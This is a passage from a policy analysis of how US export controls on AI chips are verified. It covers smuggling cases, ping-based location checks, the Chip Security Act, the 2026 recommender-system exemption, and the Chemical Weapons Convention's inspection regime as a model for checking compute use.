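A change from inference to training would not show up under this rule, and for most licensed buyers it would not be a violation. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by any method it finds appropriate, which could include a visit, but an officer who found a permitted company training a commercial model would have no violation to report. If a future exemption covered only inference, the customer lists would still help the verifier know whom to ask, but the verifier would also need a new condition on what those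 customers run.

### What got past the checks

The existing system has failed to keep large numbers of chips out of China. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. These chips are a mixture of models scattered among many owners, so a single training run using all of them is unlikely. But the same number of H100s, working together at the efficiency assumed earlier, could do a 10^26 FLOP run in less than a week.

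The scale of smuggling is also very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum for the total. Researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher in the interview, says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 per cent of smuggling is hidden. The true total is twice what investigators have found if 50 per cent is hidden, and ten times if 90 per cent is.

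Smuggling has continued despite tighter enforcement. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips reached China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. US authorities have hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, according to a Reuters investigation described in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licence requirement to advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

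In the largest case, which remains unproven, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun in March 2026 with conspiring to unlawfully export $2.5 billion of servers to China. The servers were made by Super Micro, an American company that Liaw helped found and where he had been an executive vice president and board member. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the indictment, the men sent the servers through cut-out companies in Southeast Asia, which act as intermediaries between a seller and the real buyer. If convicted, they face up to 20 years in prison.

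BIS helped lead the investigation and reports an indictment but no conviction. The company isn't a defendant. Elsewhere in the same annual report, BIS calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever and describes the routing of the servers as fact, but those are still the prosecution's claims. If they are true, the scale is large, since $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips at the H100 price given earlier, enough for a 10^26 FLOP run in just over five weeks.

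Bosch, the German engineering company, settled a case involving different products. It agreed to pay BIS about $36 million for sending Huawei and its affiliates $72.4 million worth of sensors and automotive software without the required licence. The shipments ran from September 2020 to September 2024. Bosch itself disclosed them to BIS, according to Diaz Trade Law.

Both cases concern who received the goods. An officer could in principle check this by visiting the stated address and counting them, though a front company might pass if the visit came before it shipped the servers elsewhere. Neither case involves a buyer who kept its chips and changed their use. Investigators would have much less evidence of that, because a change of use creates no shipping record, resale or unexplained payment.

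### A menu of stronger checks

Several groups have proposed ways to improve these checks without waiting for BIS to grow. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects methods that could be in place in about a year. BIS, the exporter or an accredited private auditor could carry them out, although no accreditation scheme for such auditors exists yet.

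The report recommends checking where chips are by using signals to measure their distance from trusted servers, followed by a video tour or a visit when something looks wrong. A video tour costs less than a visit, but a cheat could stage the scene or fake the footage with AI. Exporters would check buyers by using specialised software to search company filings for hidden links to banned parties. Avellar notes that this check works before a sale but can't serve as continuing monitoring.

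There are few options for checking end use. An exporter would compare the customer's declared use with public information about its business, such as corporate records. If a company says it wants chips for medical imaging but has no doctors, products or hospital contracts, the exporter should ask more questions. Cloud companies could check their customers in the same way.

This would catch a careless front company, but it would not distinguish an inference business from a training business, because the same companies do both. For example, public records would support a claim that OpenAI's chips serve its chatbot, even though about half of its computing in 2025 went to research and development. The report defines verification as obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has broken the rules. By that standard, its end-use method screens for implausible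 stories more than it verifies use, though that may be the most anyone can do within a year using public records.

### Locating a chip by its reply

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares ways to check a chip's location. Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed whether physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software and several electronic location methods were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria.

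In a ping test, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it. The server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers in different places narrow the area further. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, but can't make the signal travel faster. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to get hold of the key or make some other device answer for the chip.

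CSET simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling conditions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The researchers therefore recommend a central ping system, with inspectors following up on suspicious results. However, they think that pinging has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention, and that its main benefits would be to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. It is unknown how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

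### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some check of this kind compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips that go abroad, so that officials could reliably verify whether anyone had diverted them to a forbidden destination. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including pings and on-site audits.

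Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can put the hardware back in place or move incriminating equipment out. Her objection is reasonable, but the Commerce Department could probably fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia's representatives told him that of course they could track chips, though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

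The bill is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which in October had one version from the full House and another from a Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that members of his committee want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The group probably includes the Chip Security Act, but the report doesn't name the bills. Congress was due to release the final text of the defence bill in December.

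### What a visit or a location signal can prove about use

Supporters and critics of location tracking agree that a ping doesn't show how a chip is used. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, cites this to reassure people about privacy, since the software would confirm a chip's approximate region without letting anyone see what it trains or computes. A critic in Tech Policy Press considers it a defect, because a chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. For an exempt data centre, a ping can confirm only that the chips haven't left the region.

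During a visit, the officer can count chips, read serial numbers, and see how the machines are connected. If the exemption depends on the cluster being small or poorly connected, these observations are direct evidence of whether it still qualifies. The officer can also ask staff what they run and compare their answers with the declared use.

Counting chips works well even at a large site. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips have disappeared, an officer who picks 300 serial numbers at random from the inventory and asks to see those chips has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing. The timing of the visit matters little, since a chip sold in the spring will still be missing in the autumn. The operator could cheat by borrowing replacements or forging labels, but that takes planning and physical work.

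This arithmetic doesn't help with checks on use. A run on a fifth of those chips would take 145 days, so one surprise visit on a random day of the year would have about a 40 per cent chance of falling during it. The officer would still have to recognise the run. If she has to give notice, the operator can pause it before she arrives, and she will have almost no chance of seeing it.

An interrupted run leaves saved model files and job records, so an officer who could search the storage and read the logs might find it afterwards. BIS visits mainly serve to locate the goods and confirm the paperwork. The on-site reviews in the data-centre programme could go further, because the operator has agreed in advance to let officials look for misuse of computing power. Such a review could work well against a dishonest customer, but much less well against an operator that has had months to edit its own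 records.

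## The 2026 US exemption for recommender systems

The US exemption for commercial recommender systems depends on what the chips are computing. It is part of the November 2026 rule on remote access, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued as an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect immediately but remains open to public comment. Under the exemption, a Chinese-owned video app can, for example, use thousands of American chips in Japan to recommend videos to its viewers. If the app's owner uses those chips for a chatbot instead, that use requires a licence.

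BIS uses the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of the "AI" used in earlier rules, because Executive Order 14434 adopted the new term. The two terms mean the same thing, so the rule covers ordinary accelerators and the models that run on them.

### When a data centre needs a licence

Since November 2023, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), a company based in China has needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, but this requirement did not cover renting them. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations closes most of that gap. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre in any country if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies or others that the rule covers. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that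 something is highly probable. BIS decides applications case by case.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Strictly, the licence applies to the supply of the chips, not the cloud service. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

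The difference could matter in court. In June 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supported a bill to bring remote access under export control law, arguing that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote access. Regulating the hardware seems to avoid that problem, and it probably works for new shipments. This approach is easier to dispute for chips that arrived years ago, when the only "transfer" is a change in what the chips do or whom they serve.

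The threshold applies to "linked data centres" as a group, so an operator can't stay below it just by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each provide 500 H100s to Chinese customers exceed the threshold together, though neither does alone.

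A customer could instead rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated providers. Each provider is below the threshold and doesn't know about the other 19. Together, the 14,000 chips could do a 10^26 FLOP run in about seven months if the customer could train efficiently across all the sites. Connecting the sites might make them linked data centres, but perhaps only the customer would know they were connected.

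### When the use changes later

When a change of use after delivery triggers the licence requirement, whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, must get the licence. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove this requirement. US export law normally makes an allowance for some foreign goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that companies can't use it here.

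Suppose a data centre in Japan runs 20,000 H100s for a Chinese video app's recommender, and in March the app's owner moves 5,000 of them to its chatbot. The chatbot then has about 79,000,000 TPP, more than six times the threshold. On Morrison Foerster's reading, the rule covers a change from a permitted end use to a prohibited one, so this move would need a licence. BIS's explanation fits the case less well, because it refers to a data centre that "starts providing" computing power to Chinese companies, and this one was already doing so. It is also unclear who makes the transfer if the customer reassigns the chips with a command and the data centre's staff don't know about it.

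Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS states the recommender exemption immediately after giving this deadline, so existing recommender services can probably continue without a licence. An operator that serves both recommenders and chatbots has until the same date to determine which chips it uses for each.

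### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. These would cost about $24 million at the price given earlier. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second and need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut that to about five years, because the chip can do twice as many operations per second for the same TPP. With 16-bit numbers, the 760 H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 38 days.

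The threshold is therefore far below the roughly 7,900 H100s a developer would need to finish a 10^26 FLOP run within a year, which is more than ten times as many. But BIS also wants to control the running of advanced models, and 760 H100s can serve many chatbot users.

An exempt recommender cluster can be much larger than the threshold, since BIS's summary of the rule gives no upper limit on cluster size. The table compares the share of such a cluster that equals the threshold with the share that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year.

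| H100s in the exempt cluster | Share equal to the threshold | Share needed for 10^26 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76% | More than the whole cluster |
| 10,000 | 7.6% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 0.76% | 8% |

At the largest site, a verifier who can detect 5 per cent of the chips being switched to other work could prevent the run but not enforce the rule. Enforcing the rule requires detecting a switch of less than 1 per cent of the chips, which could easily go unnoticed among broken machines, tests and maintenance.

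The exemption's effect depends on whether the recommender's own chips count towards the 12,000,000 TPP. If they don't, the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster can lawfully use about 760 chips for any other work for the same Chinese customer. If they do, the cluster is over the threshold from the start, and moving a single chip to other work could require a licence. The first reading is easier to comply with, but it also lets every exempt operator lawfully run a language model on some chips, so an inspector who finds one still has to measure how many chips it uses.

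The threshold measures capacity and takes no account of time, so an operator could cheat during quiet hours, such as four in the morning, when fewer people watch videos. An operator that used all 100,000 chips to train a language model for six hours a night would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days. The recommender would still work normally when most people were using it, and an inspector who came during the day would find every chip running only the recommender.

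### What counts as a recommender

BIS describes the exempt systems by example, as those "used by online retailers or social media companies". It exempts them on the grounds that "these functions do not pose the same national security threat".

That reason is sensible for most of the dangers BIS lists, which include help with weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage, because a model that ranks products can't help with either. The reason is less convincing for "weaponized disinformation", which BIS also lists, because social media recommenders determine which posts people see. It also applies only while the chips run a recommender, so the exemption's safety depends on checking that nobody has moved them to a language model.

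The exemption presumably covers training recommender systems as well as running them, since it would be of little use if it covered only the finished system. A typical recommender represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and learns from past clicks or purchases which users tend to like which items. Operators retrain it often because tastes change and new items arrive.

The rule does not exempt inference in general. BIS says it wants to restrict computing power that could be used for "training or running" advanced models, so a large chatbot service for a Chinese company needs a licence even if it never changes the model's parameters. A check that only distinguishes training from inference therefore can't determine whether an operator is complying.

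| Work above the threshold for a Chinese-owned company | Licence needed under section 744.24? | Result of a training check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking videos for viewers | No | Inference |
| Retraining the video recommender | Presumably not | Training |
| Answering a chatbot's users | Yes | Inference |
| Training the chatbot's model | Yes | Training |

Even a perfect training detector would give the same result for the first and third rows, and for the second and fourth. It could still provide supporting evidence. For example, if an operator declares that it retrains its recommender for two hours each night, detecting 20 hours of training would call for an explanation.

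Telling a recommender from a language model used to be fairly easy, because much of what older recommenders do is look up entries in very large tables, which takes a lot of memory and relatively little arithmetic. But some newer recommenders use a transformer, the design behind most language models. They treat a person's viewing history as a sequence and predict the next video much as a language model predicts the next word. Others contain a language model that reads product descriptions or comments.

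A shopping company could improve its recommendations by training a large model on billions of product pages and customer reviews. The model would also learn a good deal of language, and some further training might make it a useful chatbot. An inspector who saw the original run would have trouble telling whether it was exempt, even with full access to the code, because that depends on what the company does with the model afterwards.

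A definition based on commercial function would probably exempt this model, while one based on technical design could exclude modern recommenders or admit language models built to resemble them. A stricter, output-based test would exempt only systems that rank items from a catalogue and can't write free text. Compliance would be easier to check, but the test would exclude a shopping assistant that explains its suggestions in sentences, and it still wouldn't detect whether someone had copied the model's parameters and used them elsewhere.

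The companies best placed to use the exemption also have reasons to abuse it. ByteDance runs one of the world's largest video recommenders and develops the Doubao chatbot. Alibaba runs online shops and develops the Qwen language models. There is no sign that either has misused this exemption, which is only weeks old. But companies like these have both permitted and restricted work for the same chips, and engineers who know how to switch the chips from one to the other.

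### How anyone would find out

Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release nor the summary at the head of the rule describes a method for checking that an exempt system remains a recommender. The summary does call for "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners. These checks could expose a front company with a hidden Chinese parent, but they wouldn't detect ByteDance or Alibaba moving chips from one of its own products to another, because the customer and its owner would stay the same.

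BIS may also learn less at the start, because an operator that relies on the exemption doesn't file a licence application. There is also no licence to which BIS could attach conditions. The export regulations require companies to keep contracts, invoices and similar records of controlled transactions, but these records show what the parties agreed to run and wouldn't reveal a later change from recommender systems to another workload.

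In the same rule, BIS also exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States from the licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries with a high risk of diversion. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, this exemption requires monthly reports. BIS's summary mentions no reports for recommenders. Reports would be more useful to a verifier for recommenders, because an operator can switch a recommender cluster to other work overnight, while a company seldom moves its headquarters and can hardly do so in secret.

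BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. This threat gives a host government a reason to let inspectors in, but the inspectors would still need evidence of what the chips had been doing since the last visit.

In a monthly report on exempt use, the operator could list how many chip-hours went to ranking, retraining, and everything else, and BIS could compare the figures with the app's public viewing or sales numbers. If chip use doubled while viewing stayed flat, BIS would have a reason to ask for job logs. The comparison couldn't prove diversion, because the company might have adopted a bigger recommender. It would also rely on the operator's own figures, unless hardware-signed workload certificates or some other independent record backed them up.

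### Reactions and the comment period

According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will have to interpret and enforce an exemption it did not write.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements in the rule on the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely "significant but contestable". It also advises operators with several sites to consider whether regulators might count their facilities together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. Separation would also help a verifier, because a building with a single declared use is much easier to check than one where recommenders, chatbots and other customers'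 jobs share the same machines.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that may return once operators get licences. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them abroad. The rule restricts both training and running models abroad, but running a model is easier to divide into blocks below the threshold, because separate sites can answer different users without being linked.

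The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry raise the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. Commenters could also ask BIS whether recommender chips count towards the threshold, how to treat a recommender that contains a language model, and what records an exempt operator must keep. BIS could amend the rule on any of these points, but it does not have to do so before the licence deadline on 17 February. Operators unsure whether their systems qualify may have to apply for a licence, or cut off their customers, before they get an answer.

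## Inspection of permitted facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a published method for checking permitted chemicals since it came into force in April 1997, unlike the American exemption for recommenders, which came without one. The convention's 193 member states may keep small amounts of nerve agent and run chemical plants that could help to make weapons, as long as they report what they do and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

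### Permission by purpose

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines chemical weapons partly by their owner's intent. Every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit and the types and quantities are "consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity.

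The Convention's exemption is based on use, like the one for recommenders, but it also has a condition on quantity. Inspectors can't see intent, but they can measure how much of a chemical a facility holds and ask why it needs that much.

How closely inspectors look depends on the chemical. The treaty groups the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could be used in weapons but also have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

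### How much a state may hold

For Schedule 1 chemicals, the treaty narrows the permitted purposes to research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, including testing gas masks and detectors. It also limits the quantities.

| Where | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declared to the OPCW and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole country | All four | 1 tonne held at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | Through the facilities below |
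| Single small-scale facility | All four | The national limit | Yes |
| One other protective facility | Protection | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other facilities | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The Convention also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines can't be set up to run continuously. These limits rule out an industrial plant, but they don't enforce the one-tonne ceiling, so inspectors still have to find out how many rounds of production the facility ran. If a tenth of the 500 litres became product, at about a kilogram per litre, each round would make 50 kg, and twenty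 rounds would reach a tonne.

The small laboratories at the bottom of the table are exempt from declaration and inspection, so governments have to supervise them. In Britain, 11 organisations held licences in 2025 to make, keep or use Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Two of them could produce the chemicals. Britain declares only one Schedule 1 site to the OPCW, a government site, so both producers presumably stay under 100 g.

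A hundred grams of nerve agent is very dangerous, but it is far less than an arsenal. Making a tonne in a year would take 10,000 laboratories producing 100 grams each. Small clusters of chips are much easier to pool. The draft AI treaty would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored, but five of them could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a year if they trained efficiently as a single cluster.

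### One facility through a year

Suppose a government plans to open a new single small-scale facility on 1 July 2027. The treaty requires 180 days' notice, so by 2 January the government must send the OPCW the exact location, a detailed technical description, an inventory of the equipment and detailed diagrams. Before work starts, the government and the OPCW must also conclude a facility agreement, which sets out how inspections there will work. In the initial inspection, the inspectors compare the building with the description and check the size of the vessels. The government must give another 180 days' notice before changing anything it has described.

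After that, the facility reports twice a year. At least 90 days before each new year, the government forecasts how much of each chemical the facility will make and why. Within 90 days of the year's end, it reports what actually happened, including:

- how much the facility made, by what methods and from which ingredients
- how much it used up, and for what purpose
- how much it received or shipped, and who was at the other end
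- the most it stored at any time during the year, and what it had left at the end.

A facility must report the largest amount it stored at any time during the year, which makes it harder to exceed the ceiling in June and hide this by reducing the stock before December.

Britain's single small-scale facility is at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory in Wiltshire. In 2025 Britain filed its report on the previous year on 18 March and its forecast for 2026 on 20 August, six weeks early. The OPCW inspected the facility once in 2025 and left no unresolved issues. Since 2013 the OPCW has made one Schedule 1 inspection in Britain in each odd-numbered year and none in even-numbered years.

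Other governments have filed late. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that filed forecasts for Schedule 1 facilities for 2026. Belgium, Finland and Serbia missed the deadline, Belgium by nearly five weeks. Of the 90 states that reported relevant activities of any kind for 2024, 21 were late, including Kuwait, which missed the deadline by one day less than a year. Most of these delays are probably due to slow paperwork, but verifiers can't check a site against its declaration until the declaration arrives.

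### What inspectors have to establish

At the 10 kg facilities, inspectors must verify that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemicals except those declared, that the quantities are correctly declared and "consistent with needs for the declared purpose", and that nobody diverts the chemicals to another use. The stated aim at the single small-scale facility is narrower, even though that facility can make far more: to verify that the declared quantities are correct and, in particular, that the total does not exceed one tonne. The state must still follow the general rule that quantities suit the purpose.

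Suppose a laboratory declares that it made 4 kg of nerve agent to test protective suits. Each test uses 2 grams, and the laboratory has records of 300 tests, which account for 600 grams. Under the test of need, the inspector can ask about the other 3.4 kg without proving that the laboratory has a secret weapons project.

She can also check whether the figures add up, using a material balance:

opening stock + production + receipts − consumption − shipments = closing stock

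If a laboratory starts the year with 2 kg, makes 5 kg, receives 0.5 kg, uses 4 kg and ships 1 kg, it should have 2.5 kg left. If the scales show 2.1 kg, someone has to account for the missing 0.4 kg, which could have been spilled, mismeasured or stolen.

Weighing the chemicals is essential because an account is easy to balance on paper. *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, published by BIS, the US bureau that also controls chip exports, defines storage of Schedule 1 chemicals as any quantity not accounted for as production, trade, consumption or domestic transfer. A company that follows this definition will always have a balanced account, so the account is evidence only when someone compares the storage figure with what is in the storeroom.

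Other records provide cross-checks. If a laboratory obtained enough ingredients for 10 kg and reports making 5 kg, the inspector can ask to see the remaining ingredients. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border, except for tiny medical shipments of one toxin, and both must include the transfer in their annual declarations. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) gives states standard codes for reporting why they produced, consumed or transferred these chemicals, and guidance on resolving mismatches between two countries' figures.

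Sampling can reveal production that nobody recorded. Chemicals leave residues in pipes, drains and soil, and removing every trace is much harder than rewriting a logbook. Even when the original substance has broken down, a laboratory may be able to identify the products. The OPCW sends samples to independent laboratories that must keep passing its proficiency tests.

### Lighter checks on ordinary industry

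Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors have fewer powers at plants that handle less dangerous chemicals. The treaty also covers some plants that make none of the chemicals it lists, because their equipment could make them.

| | Schedule 2 plants | Schedule 3 plants | Other chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly quantity that makes a plant liable to inspection | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | More than 200 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
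| What inspectors look for | Schedule 1 chemicals, wrong quantities and diversion | Schedule 1 chemicals and activities that don't match the declaration | Schedule 1 chemicals and activities that don't match the declaration |
| Minimum notice | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest visit, unless both sides extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Access to records | Required, as appropriate | Only if both sides agree that it would help | Only if both sides agree that it would help |
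| Sampling | Required | Optional | Optional |

The OPCW chooses which Schedule 3 and other plants to inspect partly at random. Across both groups, the treaty limits a country's yearly inspections to three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 1,000 such sites would therefore receive at most 20 inspections a year, or an average of one per site every 50 years.

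Factories that once made chemical weapons face the strictest checks. Fourteen states declared 97 of them, of which 74 were destroyed and 23 converted to peaceful use, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). For ten years after a conversion, inspectors have a right to "unimpeded access to the facility at any time". They may observe every area, activity and piece of equipment and take samples anywhere. The state must also report on the facility each year. After ten years, the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, decides what checks should continue.

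### Managed access

Companies and governments have secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, such as a drug recipe or the layout of a military base. Managed access lets an inspection go ahead while the host protects these secrets. The host's staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and log off computers. They may restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. They can also limit the inspection to a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors pick at random.

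In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has hidden is not being used to violate the treaty. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The treaty forbids the host from using these protections to conceal a violation, but an inspector outside a locked room can't easily tell whether it is doing so.

The treaty sets out these rules mainly for challenge inspections, but they also apply at the other chemical plants in the table. Where a facility agreement exists, the two sides have already settled much of this, and inspectors may move freely within the agreed limits.

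### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections take place at sites that a state has declared, so a state that wanted to break the treaty could leave a site off its list. Challenge inspections are meant for that case. Any member state can request one anywhere in another member state, and the inspected state can't refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop it.

The target government learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border. It can then propose a different boundary for the site and negotiate over it. At an undeclared site, it must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, so it can have five days or more between learning the location and admitting them. Declared sites open much sooner. While they wait, the inspectors may sample air and soil around the boundary and log the traffic that leaves.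 Once admitted, they have 84 hours in total to inspect the site unless the government agrees to more.

According to the OPCW, no state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, though the organisation holds exercises to keep its inspectors ready. Some governments may have suspected cheating without requesting an inspection. The political risk probably deters them, since an inspection that finds nothing may help the accused state.

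### What inspections have found

The OPCW carried out 200 inspections of permitted facilities in 2024: 11 at Schedule 1 sites, 42 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 137 at other chemical plants (OPCW, 2025). Schedule 1 inspections averaged about 21 inspector-days, compared with about 8 at the other chemical plants. An American export control officer averages two or three checks a week, and so has far less time for each.

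By the end of August 2025, inspectors had carried out 4,891 inspections of permitted facilities since 1997, in more than 80 countries. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records that China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024. So China admits foreign inspectors to industrial sites under a treaty that binds its rivals equally. Member states have agreed a budget for 241 inspections of permitted facilities in 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

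It is harder to find out what these visits have uncovered, because much of the information they produce is confidential. Britain's five inspections in 2025 left no unresolved issues, and there seems to be no public case of a routine industry inspection exposing a weapons programme. This record is consistent with inspections deterring cheats, but also with cheats avoiding the places that get inspected.

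A state's declaration can be incomplete, as the case of Syria shows. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, and an international mission removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of chemicals. In January 2016 the OPCW verified that everything Syria had declared was gone, but it could never verify that the declaration was complete. It also documented many chemical attacks after Syria joined and attributed some of them to the Syrian armed forces. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, according to the think tank FDD (2025).

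After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities began to cooperate, and OPCW teams visited sites including two of the old government's research centres. By July 2025 the organisation's head had "no doubt" that the previous authorities had continuously tried to mislead his staff about the extent of the programme (OPCW, 2025). The organisation has kept a continuous presence in Damascus since October 2025, and its teams have found more information to support its earlier findings (OPCW, 2026). The Security Council heard in March 2026 that at least two of the places they visited might be sites that Syria should have declared (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Further visits were then on hold because of fighting in the region.

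Checking the declared stock could not have exposed the weapons Syria had not declared, because the declared stock had been destroyed. The evidence came from gaps in Syria's paperwork, from investigations of the attacks, and finally from a new government that gave inspectors access. A secret AI training run might produce no event like an attack to investigate until someone used the model, and perhaps not even then.

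### What carries over to chips

The Convention's most useful idea for AI hardware is checking whether the quantity of an item fits its purpose. A verifier can ask whether customers' demand for inference explains the size of a data centre.

Suppose an operator says that its 100,000 H100s serve a chatbot with 200 million daily users, and that the model processes 5,000 word fragments a day for each user, or 10^12 in total. If the model uses 10^11 parameters for each fragment, it needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP to process one. Chips often wait for data during inference, so suppose they average a tenth of their peak speed. The data centre could then process about 4.3 × 10^12 fragments a day, and the declared demand would use 23 per cent of its capacity. Even if the operator needs twice that much capacity for busy hours, more than half of the chips would be unexplained.

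The operator might reply that its chips average only a twentieth of their peak speed. In that case, the same demand, with the same allowance for busy hours, would account for 93 per cent of the capacity. The verifier could partly check this by timing the operator's model on a sample of the chips, much as the Convention measures a chemical plant's capacity by test runs. But she would still be relying on estimates of peak demand, spare capacity and the number of users. The method is unlikely to be accurate to within 8 per cent of the site's capacity, which is all an operator needs to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year. It could still expose a site built several times too large for its declared purpose.

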